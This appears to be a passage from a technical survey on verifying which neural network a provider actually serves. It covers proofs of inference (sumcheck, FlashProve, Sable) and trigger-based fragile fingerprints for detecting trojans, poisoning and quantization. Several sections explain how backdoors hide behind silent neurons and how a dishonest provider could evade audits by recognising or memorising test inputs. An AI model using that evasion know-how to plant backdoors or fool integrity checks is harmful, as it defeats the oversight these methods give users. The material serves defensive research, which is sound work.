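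The check can be much cheaper than the model's own computation because it tests the arithmetic at random points. Many recent systems use a method called sumcheck. Take a classifier with weights (2, −1) and the input (3, 1), whose score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Each pair of numbers defines a straight line. The weights give W(t) = 2 − 3t, which equals 2 at t = 0 and −1 at t = 1, and the input gives X(t) = 3 − 2t. Their product is

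P(t) = 6 − 13t + 6t²,

and the score is P(0) + P(1) = 6 − 1 = 5. The provider claims a score of 5 and sends P. The user confirms that P(0) + P(1) is 5, then picks a random point, say t = 4, and calculates P(4) = 50 and X(4) = −5. The provider must now reveal W(4) and prove that the value agrees with the commitment. It is −10, and −10 × −5 = 50, so the user accepts.

If the provider instead used the weights (1, −1) and got a score of 2, its product would be 3 − 8t + 4t². This passes the first test because 3 − 1 = 2, but at t = 4 it gives 35, while the committed weights give 50. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a false claim passes only if the user happens to pick one of them. The proof system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses sumcheck and draws such points from a set of about 2^124.

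For longer lists of weights, the two sides repeat this exchange, halving the list each round. In Solberg's system, the proof works backwards through the network, reducing a claim about the output to claims about the layer before it. Tables replace functions that are hard to express as sums and products. The random points come from a hash of the messages so far, so the provider can prepare the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

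The example also shows why the proof needs masking. The user learned W(4), and a second point on the line would reveal both weights. Solberg's proofs have no masking, and he estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a private model's weights, so he intends them for open models.

### A proof for a 400-billion-parameter model

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, an open-source prototype that hides the weights. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and that the commitment, a 6.5 MB file that a user downloads once, can be used for roughly 16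 million requests.

With one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores, the prover then handled about 110 tokens per second. At that rate, a request of 1,024 tokens takes 9.3 seconds of GPU time, but the prover works in batches of 24, so a full batch would take nearly four minutes. Each proof was 18.78 MB, and a user could check it without a GPU in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

Proving took the provider about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model with vLLM, a widely used inference program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that the comparison is with prompt processing, in which a model reads many tokens at once. Writing a reply one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio should be lower for requests with long replies.

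Even so, progress has been rapid. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took over six minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The systems used different GPUs and proved different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

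| System | Model | Tokens covered | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference, length not given | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 | 9.3 s per request, in batches | 18.78 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | No |

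Solberg reports that Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce a proof as his own serving program takes to compute the same tokens, and that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

Gong and colleagues consider having the provider prove only the answers that a user selects afterwards, which could reduce the bill. At 72 times the cost of producing an answer, proofs for 1% of requests would add about 72% to the computing bill. If the provider used a cheaper model for a tenth of its answers, ten randomly chosen audits would have a 65% chance of including at least one of those answers.

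### The gap between the proven model and the served one

By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the most probable continuation of the text before it. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, adds that FlashProve does not check random sampling and accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Sable covers the entire reply, including the random sampling.

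These systems also prove the computations of a model that works in whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding depends on the order of operations. FlashProve's whole-number model chose a different top token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If differences occurred independently at the 6.8% rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong reports that none of 192 floating-point replies matched throughout in Anthropic's tests. An honest provider that wants to prove its exact answers therefore has to serve the whole-number model. The loss of quality may be modest, since Solberg's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

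Song proposes to prove the floating-point computation by checking randomly chosen pieces of it within a rounding tolerance. If a share σ of the work is wrong, k samples expose it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k, the same formula as for triggers. This method needs many more samples than triggers do, because a provider can redo the proof in private until the samples miss the bad pieces. With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−105, so the chance that any of 2^64 attempts succeeds is at most 2^−41. The drawback is that a provider that skips just under half of the work on every reply passes by design. The single-author preprint reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the method is not yet a less compute-intensive substitute.

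### The right weights, and a willing provider

Neither a signed report nor a proof shows that the weights were sound when somebody first hashed them. If an attacker inserted a backdoor before that, the backdoored model passes every check. A provider can also commit to a misleading model. Gong and colleagues construct a "hollow" model, which has the layers and parameter count of a large network but has its weights set so that a much smaller network produces nearly all of the output. Its proofs are valid because they show only that the answers came from the model the provider committed to.

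The user needs a commitment from a trustworthy source. If a model's weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from them. A developer that rents servers can compute the commitment before uploading a private model, then publish the commitment. When the developer is also the host, outside evaluators could test the committed model, and users could then confirm that they are getting the model the evaluators tested.

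These methods work only if the provider takes part, either by running enclaves and publishing the code that runs in them or by producing proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research institute FAR.AI, argues that developers benefit because the same methods protect their models against insiders and tampering. Tinfoil and Cohere already sell attested services, but Anthropic has announced no plans to add FlashProve to its commercial products.

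A trigger set does not need the provider's cooperation, because a provider that never agreed to an audit still answers the test inputs like any other queries. Language models that sample their replies require statistical tests instead. A match is weaker evidence than a proof, because it covers only the test queries, while a proof covers the particular answer a customer relies on. Solberg puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 2^−103, compared with 1 in 128 for an altered model passing seven triggers that each independently detect the change half the time. But unlike attested hardware, a trigger set does not depend on a chip vendor's keys, so it could expose a substitution by a host that has extracted them.

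## Sensitive-Sample fingerprints: weights needed to make the test, not to run it

A customer who uploads a network cannot know how somebody might later alter it, so a good trigger set must detect as many kinds of change as possible. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) describes a way to calculate such inputs, which it calls Sensitive-Samples. The paper is the conference version of their 2018 preprint, *VerIDeep*, and Gao and colleagues credit it with starting work on fragile fingerprints for neural networks.

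### What the customer holds

The customer has a reference copy of the target model and can compute anything with it before the upload, but afterwards has only black-box access to the served model. He and colleagues point out that hashing also assumes a reference copy, since computing a hash requires the file. The customer may have downloaded the network from a public collection rather than trained it. Anyone with a computer that can run a published model could therefore make triggers for it.

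The attacker may be an intruder or the provider itself, and He and colleagues make no assumption about how much of the network the attacker changes. They leave out attacks on the program that runs the network, which they think attested hardware should handle. A trigger would still expose such an attack if it changed the network's answer to that trigger.

### From a change in the weights to a change in the output

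Let W be the weights under consideration and f_i(W, x) the probability that the network gives to class i for the input x. Somebody adds an unknown change Δw to the weights. If the change is small, the output moves by approximately

f_i(W + Δw, x) − f_i(W, x) ≈ g_i · Δw.

Here g_i is the gradient of output i with respect to the weights, a list with one rate of change per weight. The dot product multiplies each rate by the change in its weight and adds up the results. The approximation drops all terms with squares or products of the changes, so it gets less accurate as the alteration gets bigger.

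The customer wants an input that makes the squared difference, (g_i · Δw)², as large as possible without knowing Δw. He and colleagues go straight from this expression to the claim that it is proportional to ‖g_i‖², the sum of the squared rates. For one particular alteration that need not be true, because the effects of different weights can cancel. It does hold on average if the changes are independent of one another, with mean zero and the same variance σ². Multiplying out the square gives terms of the form g_ij g_ik Δw_j Δw_k. The expected value of Δw_j Δw_k is zero for two different weights and σ² when j and k are the same weight, which leaves

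E[(g_i · Δw)²] = σ² Σ_j g_ij² = σ² ‖g_i‖².

Adding up all the outputs gives an expected squared change of σ² S(x), where

S(x) = Σ_i ‖g_i‖²

is the sensitivity of the input x. The variance σ² depends on the attacker and not on the input, so whichever input has the largest S also has the largest expected change, however strong the alteration is.

For the earlier classifier with weights (2, −1), the probability p of class A changes at the rate p(1 − p)x₁ with respect to the first weight and p(1 − p)x₂ with respect to the second. The probability of class B is 1 − p, so it changes at the same rates in the opposite direction, which doubles the total.

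| Input | p | p(1 − p) | x₁² + x₂² | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 9 | 0.00011 |
| (1, 1.9) | 0.525 | 0.2494 | 4.61 | 0.57 |

The input near the tie is more than 5,000 times as sensitive, even though its coordinates are smaller overall. The objective therefore favours inputs near the decision boundary, although it has no term for the boundary.

The same classifier shows how changes can cancel out and escape a trigger. If somebody changes the weights to (2.19, −1.1), the score of (1, 1.9) is 2.19 − 2.09 = 0.1, the same as before. With only two weights, a second trigger that isn't a multiple of the first would expose the change. A large network has millions of weights, so for any handful of triggers, some combinations of changes cancel on all of them. An attacker who doesn't know the triggers would have to find such a combination by luck.

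### The search, and the step that needs the weights

To find a sensitive input, He and colleagues use projected gradient ascent:

1. The customer starts from a natural image.
2. Using the reference copy, the customer computes the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights, and from them the sensitivity S.
3. The customer computes how S changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises S.
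4. Any pixel value that has left the permitted range of 0 to 255 goes back to the nearest end of it. This is the projection.
5. The customer repeats steps 2 to 4 until the image differs from the original by more than a set limit, or for at most 1,000 rounds, and then records the image and the reference copy's answer.

Steps 2 and 3 need the weights. Someone who can only query a network can estimate the gradient with respect to the input by changing a pixel slightly and measuring how the output changes. Estimating the gradient with respect to a weight in the same way would require querying a network in which that weight was different, and the API offers only one network. Recording the answers in step 5 requires only queries.

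A table in the conference paper compares Sensitive-Samples with adversarial examples (inputs modified to make a network give a wrong answer) and lists Sensitive-Samples as white-box to generate and black-box to use. The preprint's list of contributions is easier to misread because it describes the generation approach as needing only black-box access to the cloud model. That is correct, but the customer also needs the reference copy to generate the samples.

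The limit on how far the image may change is meant to keep the provider from recognising it as a test, but it reduces sensitivity somewhat. When He and colleagues removed the limit and ran the search for 50,000 rounds, sensitivity rose and then levelled off while the image drifted further from the original photograph. They offer only example pictures as evidence that the test images look ordinary. The faces show mild artefacts, and in one dataset the images came out brighter because many pixels had reached the maximum value. A provider could screen for such traces with software, which may detect what a person would miss.

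### Silent neurons

Some weights have no effect on a network's answer to a given input. Many networks use a rule called ReLU, under which a neuron passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative value with zero. If a neuron's output is α, a connection with weight w carries wα to the next layer, and that amount changes at the rate α as w changes. When the neuron outputs zero, the rate is also zero, from which He and colleagues conclude that small changes to w have no effect. Larger changes have no effect either, because wα is still zero.

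A trojan could exploit this. Suppose that the output of a neuron in the last hidden layer (the layer just before the output layer) is zero for ordinary photographs but positive when a person wears the attacker's glasses. The attacker increases the weight of the connection from that neuron to one man's name, so the network now gives that name to anyone wearing the glasses. For any test input that leaves the neuron at zero, the network still returns exactly the recorded probabilities.

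He and colleagues respond by choosing triggers that activate neurons the others leave inactive. They first generate a large pool of Sensitive-Samples and record which neurons each one activates. They pick the sample that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In their illustration, the first image covers eight neurons and three candidates would add four, eight and three more, so they choose the one that adds eight. This procedure, called Maximum Active-Neuron Cover, also needs the reference copy, because an API does not show which neurons were active.

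Finding the best set is computationally hard, and this greedy procedure does not always find it. Suppose image A activates neurons 1 to 4, image B activates 1, 2 and 5, and image C activates 3, 4 and 6. The procedure picks A first, and adding either B or C brings the total to only five neurons, whereas B and C together would have activated all six. On the face-recognition network in the experiments, ten selected samples activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. None of the ten activated the other 800, so the samples would not have detected a change confined to those neurons' outgoing connections.

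### What the original experiments found

He and colleagues altered three networks in four ways. They planted a trojan in VGG-Face, a 16-layer face recogniser, by retraining selected neurons until the network misnamed every face with the attacker's pattern. They poisoned a seven-layer traffic-sign classifier in two ways, so that one version misread stop signs as some other sign and another misread them as a speed limit of 100 km/h. They compressed a seven-layer image classifier by reducing its weights from 32 bits to 8.

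For each attack they built a pool of 100 Sensitive-Samples, selected a few by neuron cover and applied the one-mismatch rule to the top-1 labels. They repeated this 10,000 times, with these results:

| Alteration | One sample | Two samples | Three samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in VGG-Face | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.68% | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 97.90% | 99.97% | 100% |
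| Compression to 8 bits | 50.29% | 84.68% | 95.23% |

The conference version used pools of 500 samples and a compressed network retrained to recover most of its accuracy. The results were almost the same: one sample detected the compression 51.07% of the time, and two samples detected it 84.44% of the time.

The papers describe one altered network per attack, so these percentages are not the share of altered networks that a test flags. The repetitions appear to have drawn new triggers each time without repeating the attack. If so, 94.1% is the chance that one trigger exposes this particular trojan. The experiments cannot show how that chance varies between trojans, and that variation matters more to a customer who faces an unknown attacker.

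Neuron cover selects the second sample to activate neurons that the first one missed, which can explain why two samples detected the compression more often than the 75.3% that independence predicts. It also seems to improve the choice of the first sample, which is the one that activates the most neurons and so leaves the fewest weights hidden behind inactive neurons. On the traffic-sign network that misread stop signs as any other sign, one sample selected by neuron cover did 15 percentage points better than one drawn at random from the pool.

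To see how much the calculated inputs help, He and colleagues also sent ordinary validation images. The next table shows how many images are needed to detect the alteration at least 99% of the time.

| Alteration | Ordinary images | Sensitive-Samples drawn at random | Sensitive-Samples chosen by neuron cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in VGG-Face | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 83 | 4 | 2 |
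| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 77 | 3 | 2 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 126 | 20 | 8 |

He and colleagues advertise needing up to 103 times fewer test images. That figure is for the speed-limit attack when the customer accepts one miss in 100 million, which takes 309 ordinary images or three Sensitive-Samples. For compression, the reduction is between 10 and 16 times. Their compression figures are also inconsistent. One table lists a miss rate of 0.04% with eight samples, but another lists 18 samples as the number needed to get below 0.1%.

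Exposing the trojan takes fewer ordinary images than one might expect, since such attacks are supposed to leave normal behaviour alone. If 21 images expose it 99% of the time, each has about a one in five chance of doing so, compared with about one in twenty on Le Merrer and Trédan's trojaned network. VGG-Face was right about only 74.8% of faces before the attack, so many images were probably near a boundary, where retraining easily changes the label. For a customer who pays a fraction of a cent per query, 21 ordinary images might be a good test for such a trojan, but they would be of little use if the attacker had tuned the trojan to leave ordinary labels unchanged.

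He and colleagues also tried adding random noise to images, rotating them and distorting them, none of which requires the weights. All three methods detected the VGG-Face trojan more often than unmodified images did but less often than Sensitive-Samples did, and the modified images looked less natural.

They also added noise with a standard deviation of one to randomly chosen weights of a single-layer network that recognised 40 people's faces. When they changed 1% of the weights, they detected more than 95% of the alterations. Unlike the other tests, this one varied the alteration, but a single-layer network has no hidden neurons that could become inactive. Noise of that size is also large for many trained networks, so the result is weak evidence that the method would detect subtle edits to deep ones.

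### How much the answer contains

The results so far assume that the API returns only the top label. When it returned the top three, a single Sensitive-Sample detected all four alterations every time, because a change too small to replace the top label can still reorder the labels below it. For compression, the detection rate with one sample rose from 50.29% to 100%.

Probabilities helped less consistently. On VGG-Face, adding the top class's probability to two decimal places raised detection with one sample from 94.1% to 99.6%. On the traffic-sign network that misread stop signs as any other sign, even adding the probabilities of all classes raised detection by only about one percentage point, to 88.76%, because most of them rounded to zero. Rounding does not affect ranked labels.

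The winning label's probability seems to have made the test worse at detecting compression. With three samples, detection fell from 95.23% to 87.94%. He and colleagues explain that most of the winning probabilities rounded to 100% both before and after compression. But a customer who sees both the label and the probability can flag a change in either, so they cannot do worse than with the label alone. The lower figure presumably comes from comparing only the probabilities.

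### Whether the claims hold

He and colleagues say their method can detect arbitrary changes, but in all their experiments they computed the sensitivity only for the last layer's weights. They say they chose this layer because every attack they know of modifies it and the output depends on it most directly.

With this restriction, the sensitivity is the product of two factors. The first depends only on the output probabilities, and is zero when one class has all the probability and a quarter when two classes tie at one half each. The second is the sum of the squared activations in the last hidden layer, plus one if the biases (constants that the last layer adds to its scores) also count. The search therefore finds images that produce a near-tie between classes and strongly activate the last hidden layer. Altering an earlier layer can still change the answer to such an image, because it changes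 the activations that reach the last layer, and a small shift is enough to break a near-tie. But the search doesn't select images for their sensitivity to earlier layers, and every attack tested changed the last layer. Flipping bits in memory can alter any layer by itself, so changes confined to earlier layers are possible but remain untested.

They also claim a guarantee of no false alarms, which assumes that the network is deterministic. Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, object that this is "not quite true", because results vary slightly with the compiler and the hardware. They therefore raise an alarm only if a probability changes by at least one percentage point. When they stored the weights of five small networks in 16 bits instead of 32, the probabilities changed by at most 0.004 points, far below the threshold.

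A customer who receives only labels cannot set such a threshold, since a label either changes or doesn't. The inputs closest to a tie between labels are the best at detecting small alterations, but for the same reason numerical noise is most likely to change their labels. The customer can use the reference copy to discard triggers that are too close to a tie, though this makes the test somewhat less sensitive. Docena and colleagues treat a change from 32 to 16 bits as innocent, but a customer who pays for full precision might call it a breach.

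Every legitimate update to the network requires new Sensitive-Samples. Making one took 3.2 seconds on average on a single consumer graphics card, so a pool of 500 to select from takes about 27 minutes. The owner of a small network can therefore replace them fairly quickly, but a reseller without the weights has to wait for the developer to supply a new set.

He and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method. This attacker makes Sensitive-Samples from the intact network and trains the altered one to answer them correctly, hoping it will also answer the customer's correctly. In the tests, this extra training made the alteration easier to detect. With one trigger, the chance of missing the attack that produced arbitrary wrong answers on stop signs fell from 12.26% to 4.82%, and the chance of missing the speed-limit attack fell from 2.20% to 0.02%. They suggest that the extra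 training moves the network further from the original, which other Sensitive-Samples then detect.

The attacker in this test did not have the customer's own triggers. A provider receives them with the first check, and if it realises what they are, it can store the right answers for next time. A customer who holds the reference copy can avoid this by making new triggers for every check, which takes only seconds per trigger. A user who received a fixed list from the developer cannot make new ones.

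Such a user also has to trust whoever made the list. Wang and colleagues call most earlier integrity checks "private" because they serve honest parties who have access to the parameters and training data. They warn that a dishonest verification service could rig the result, for example by supplying a hash of a compromised version. It could also rig Sensitive-Samples by computing the inputs and expected answers from the compromised network, which would then pass every test.

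### Other ways to search for sensitive inputs

Later researchers also used inputs that react to changes in the weights, but found them differently. *AID* (2021) introduced test inputs called edge-points. Making them still requires the weights, but verification needs only the top-1 label. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, AID improves the search for active neurons and also requires the inputs to lie close to the decision boundary. He and colleagues' objective tends to produce such inputs but does not require them, and a customer who sees only labels can't detect even a large change in the probabilities unless the top label also changes. With at most four edge-points, AID detected eight kinds of alteration, including backdoors, poisoning and compression, reportedly without false alarms. The two sets of published results are not enough to determine which method is better, and researchers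 compared such methods directly only later.

In *Secure and verifiable inference in deep neural networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) combined Sensitive-Samples with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with data it cannot read. Their encryption scheme supports only additions and multiplications, which are enough to compute a polynomial but not ReLU, because ReLU requires checking whether a number is negative. They therefore replace the network's activation functions with low-degree polynomials before generating the triggers.

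This could help integrity checking in two ways. The provider cannot inspect encrypted inputs for signs of a test. Silent neurons should also be rare, because a polynomial is zero only at isolated points, while ReLU gives zero for every negative value. However, the customer has to adopt the polynomial version of the network as the target model, and the provider has to run the encrypted service. *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* notes that Xu and colleagues, like He and colleagues, still need the target network's parameters to generate the triggers.

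Docena and colleagues replace the gradient search with a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. They don't ask for the most sensitive image. They ask for any image close to a given photograph that the intact network classifies as before, but whose score would rise by a set amount after a typical trojan attack. Based on earlier observations of trojans, they assume that the attack increases 30% of the last layer's weights by between 0.05 and 0.25 and leaves the rest unchanged or lowers them. If δ is this assumed change and A the activations in the last hidden layer, the main condition is

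δ · A ≥ 1.

The experiment used a network with about 6,750 parameters that distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs in greyscale images of 14 by 14 pixels. After 71 seconds, the solver found an image for which a trojaned copy's output probability differed from the original's by 7.44 percentage points, well above the one-point threshold. A shift of that size will often leave the label unchanged, so the customer needs access to the probabilities at verification.

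The solver can handle conditions that a gradient search can't, and it doesn't depend on a good starting point. ReLU makes the problem hard because each neuron can either pass on its value or replace it with zero, so 60 neurons allow 2^60 combinations. As a shortcut, Docena and colleagues run the training data through the network, note what each neuron usually does and have the solver try that combination first. The solver then lets the least predictable neurons vary, one at a time. This raised the number of networks it could solve from two to five out of six, but it still couldn't solve the largest, which has layers of 90, 60 and 30 neurons. Docena and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot yet handle modern convolutional networks. The method also assumes one type of attack, so it no longer aims to detect unknown changes. It needs all the weights, and the shortcut also needs the training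 data.

Kuttichira and co-workers (2022) used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier attempts and uses it to choose the next one. This generally requires only the value of the quantity being maximised, not its gradients. Here, that quantity is how much the output changes when the network is altered, so measuring it still requires access to the weights, in a copy that one can change. Gao and colleagues therefore list this method too as white-box for generating triggers and black-box for using them.

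## Fragile triggers said to need only queries: Yin and colleagues, 2022 and 2023

A reseller who has never seen a network's weights cannot compute Sensitive-Samples. Three related schemes seem to avoid this limitation, because their designers describe them as black-box. Zhaoxia Yin of East China Normal University worked on all three. The 2021 scheme retrains the network so that chosen images become sensitive to later changes. The 2022 and 2023 schemes leave the network unchanged and search for images that are already sensitive.

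### Moving the boundary to the triggers

Most trigger schemes look for inputs close to the decision boundary. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*, start from arbitrary images and retrain the network until the boundary passes close to them. The developer uses a secret key to generate pseudo-random images and numbers them. With ten classes, image 0 gets label 0, image 1 gets label 1, and image 10 gets label 0 again. The labels have nothing to do with what the images show, so the developer has to teach them to the network, alternating between two stages:

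1. The developer fine-tunes the network on the triggers and a tenth of the original training images, with the usual training loss for classifiers.
2. The developer fine-tunes the network on the triggers alone, with the loss L = −log p_key + α · Var(p).

Here p_key is the probability that the network gives to the preset label, so the first term is small when this probability is high. Var(p) is the variance of the class probabilities, which is zero when they are all equal, and α sets how much the variance counts. Training stops once the network gives every trigger its preset label and its accuracy on ordinary images reaches a target the developer chose beforehand.

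The first stage alone would produce a robust watermark, because the network would classify the triggers with high confidence and later fine-tuning would rarely change those outputs. The second stage removes that confidence. Zhu and colleagues plotted the network's internal features and found that the triggers had moved from the middle of each class's cluster towards its edge.

For verification, Zhu and colleagues apply the one-mismatch rule to the triggers' labels. They also count how many triggers fall into each class and raise an alarm if the counts have become more uneven. The counting test cannot detect anything the label test misses, because the counts change only if a label does, and it misses cases where two triggers swap labels. It might help to identify the kind of alteration, because the counts became much more uneven after fine-tuning on poisoned images than after fine-tuning on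 the original ones. The poisoned sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, contained 75 altered images, or 0.15% of the training set.

The scheme requires write access at setup and slightly changes the network's ordinary behaviour. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation*, the 2022 paper by Yin, Yin and Zhang, gives a larger loss in its comparison on CIFAR-10, where the 18-layer classifier ResNet18 scored 91.2% before marking and 90.3% afterwards. Zhaoxia Yin and Xinpeng Zhang worked on both papers, so the larger figure does not come solely from a competing group. The result depends partly on the accuracy target at which the developer stops training, and the later paper does not give the target it used.

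### Training a generator against an unchanged network

Yin, Yin and Zhang avoid the loss of accuracy by training a second network, called a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image. They start with 100 lists of 512 random numbers and a list of 100 labels, which they call the secret key. In each round the generator produces 100 images and the target model classifies them. The training then adjusts the generator's weights to reduce

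L = −log p_key + a · Var(p).

The loss is the same as in the second stage of the 2021 scheme, but here it updates only the generator. Training ends when the target model gives each image the label in the key. Because the target model has not changed, the trigger set is a fingerprint, although the paper calls it a watermark.

The two terms pull in opposite directions. The first is smallest when the key label has all the probability, and the second when every class has the same. To see where they balance, suppose there are ten classes, the key label has probability q, and the other nine share the rest equally. The variance is then (q − 0.1)²/9, and the loss is lowest where

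q (q − 0.1) = 4.5 / a.

If the penalty weight a is below 5, no probability satisfies this equation, and the best solution is for the target model to give the key label a probability of 1, just as it would be without the penalty. As a rises above 5, the best value of q falls towards 0.1. The table compares these calculated values with the paper's measurements on ResNet18. The researchers fine-tuned the last layer for 60 rounds and averaged the share of triggers that kept their labels.

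| Penalty weight a | Best probability of the key label (calculated) | Probability of each other class (calculated) | Triggers that kept their label (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | All |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 56% |
| 200 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 400 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 34% |
| 800 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 26% |

With a weight of 1, the test would have missed the fine-tuning completely. With a weight of 800, about three quarters of the labels changed on average, and the results were similar for networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers.

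The paper also reports results for generators trained with parts of the loss removed. With no variance penalty, the target model gave one class a probability of 99.8% on an example trigger. With the full loss and a weight of 200, the leading class had 24.5% and five others had between 14.6% and 14.9%. A generator trained on the variance alone produced a closer tie, with five classes between 18.2% and 21.6%, but the developer then cannot choose the labels in advance and has to record the ones the target model outputs.

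More classes require a larger penalty. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the balance is at q (q − 0.01) = 49.5/a, so a weight of 200 would leave the key label at about 50%. Yin, Yin and Zhang raised the weight to 4,000, which lowers the calculated value to about 12%. Fine-tuning the last layer then changed at least three of the 100 triggers in every round, and 32 on average.

These triggers look like noise, so a provider could recognise them as a test. In the experiments, the labels in the key also cycled through the classes in order, so a provider that spotted the test could have guessed the right answers. A real key would need random labels. Gao and colleagues add in their survey that such generators are difficult to train and may not settle on a stable solution.

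### Pushing photographs towards a tie

In *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023) replace the generator with real photographs. During training, a network may classify some images correctly in one round and wrongly in the next. Yin and colleagues observed that the network spreads its probabilities unusually evenly across the classes for these images. The recipient of a finished network cannot watch its training to find such images, so their method makes them from ordinary ones.

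With n classes, the method measures how uneven the probabilities are by

D = Σ_i (p_i − 1/n)² p_i,

which is zero when all the classes tie. It then changes the image x repeatedly by the rule

x' = x + ε sign(∇D).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε. After up to 10,000 steps, the maker records the image and the target model's label for it.

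The plus sign in the published rule appears to be a mistake, because it would make the probabilities less even. The earlier classifier, with weights (2, −1), gives the input (1, 1) a score of 1 and a probability of 0.731 for class A. For two classes, D is (p − 0.5)², which is 0.053 here. The gradient of D is (0.182, −0.091), so the signs are (1, −1). With ε = 0.1, adding gives (1.1, 0.9) and raises D to 0.082, while subtracting gives (0.9, 1.1) and lowers D to 0.028. The paper's graphs show D falling and the probabilities becoming more even, so the experiments presumably subtracted.

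The size of ε also affects how close the score gets to the boundary. In the example, each step changes the score by 0.3, so the score falls from 1 to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, then overshoots to −0.2 and alternates between 0.1 and −0.2. With ε = 0.01, it would end up alternating between 0.01 and −0.02, which is ten times closer.

A tie among many classes is better for detecting alterations than a tie between two. Suppose k classes tie exactly, and an alteration adds an independent random amount, drawn from the same distribution, to each of their scores. Each class is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the recorded label stays the same with probability 1/k. A two-way tie therefore reveals the alteration with probability 1/2, and a ten-way tie with probability 9/10.

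Yin and colleagues tested their triggers by adding random noise to all the weights of trained networks. For each of four image collections, the next table shows the smallest noise they tried and the average share of images whose label changed.

| Images | Classes | Standard deviation of the noise | Ordinary test images | 2022 triggers | 2023 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 82% |
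| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.05% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.001 | 2.12% | 1% | 56% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 200 | 0.0001 | 1.47% | 5% | 22% |

If triggers changed independently, exposing the CIFAR-10 noise with 99% probability would take four of the 2023 triggers, compared with 228 of the 2022 triggers. The advantage of the 2023 triggers is smaller for larger alterations. With noise of 0.001 on TinyImageNet, 94% of the 2023 triggers and 82% of the 2022 triggers changed. Images of random noise rarely changed on any of the networks, although Le Merrer and Trédan had found such images surprisingly effective on small digit classifiers.

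Yin and colleagues point out that noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 is too weak to serve an attacker's purpose. The test is therefore sensitive to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Rounding a weight of 0.05 to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change it by 0.00012, so the triggers would probably raise an alarm even if the host had only changed the number format. Differences in hardware could also cause false alarms, as with Sensitive-Samples. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 paper measures how often an unaltered network fails the test.

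The modified photographs look much more natural than the 2022 triggers. On TinyImageNet, the paper reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 55 decibels between the trigger and the original. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this corresponds to a typical change of about 0.45 per pixel value. Ordinary image files store only whole numbers, so saving the trigger in one would erase or distort much of the change. The maker could round the image before recording its label, but the rounded image might be further from the tie. The paper does not report a test of this.

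*Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, on which Zhaoxia Yin and Gao also worked, tested the 2023 method again with less favourable results. After gentle fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, with a learning rate of 0.00001, about 31% of the triggers changed, compared with the 75% reported in the 2023 paper at the same rate. The two tests used different networks, and the later one made its triggers with ε = 0.001 instead of 0.00001, which could have left them further from the boundary.

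In the later test, the method also did worse on networks with many classes. After 1,000 steps, the spread of the network's output scores relative to their mean was 0.07 with 10 classes, 4.46 with 43 and 41.95 with 102. A single trigger detected a backdoor 62% of the time with 10 classes, but 27% with 102. The researchers suggest that an image on the boundary can still respond weakly to changes in the network because it activates too few neurons. He and colleagues had addressed this problem by choosing triggers that together activate many neurons. However, random pairs of the 2023 triggers were better at detecting 8-bit quantization than the newer method's own pairs on all three networks.

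### The gradient that both methods use

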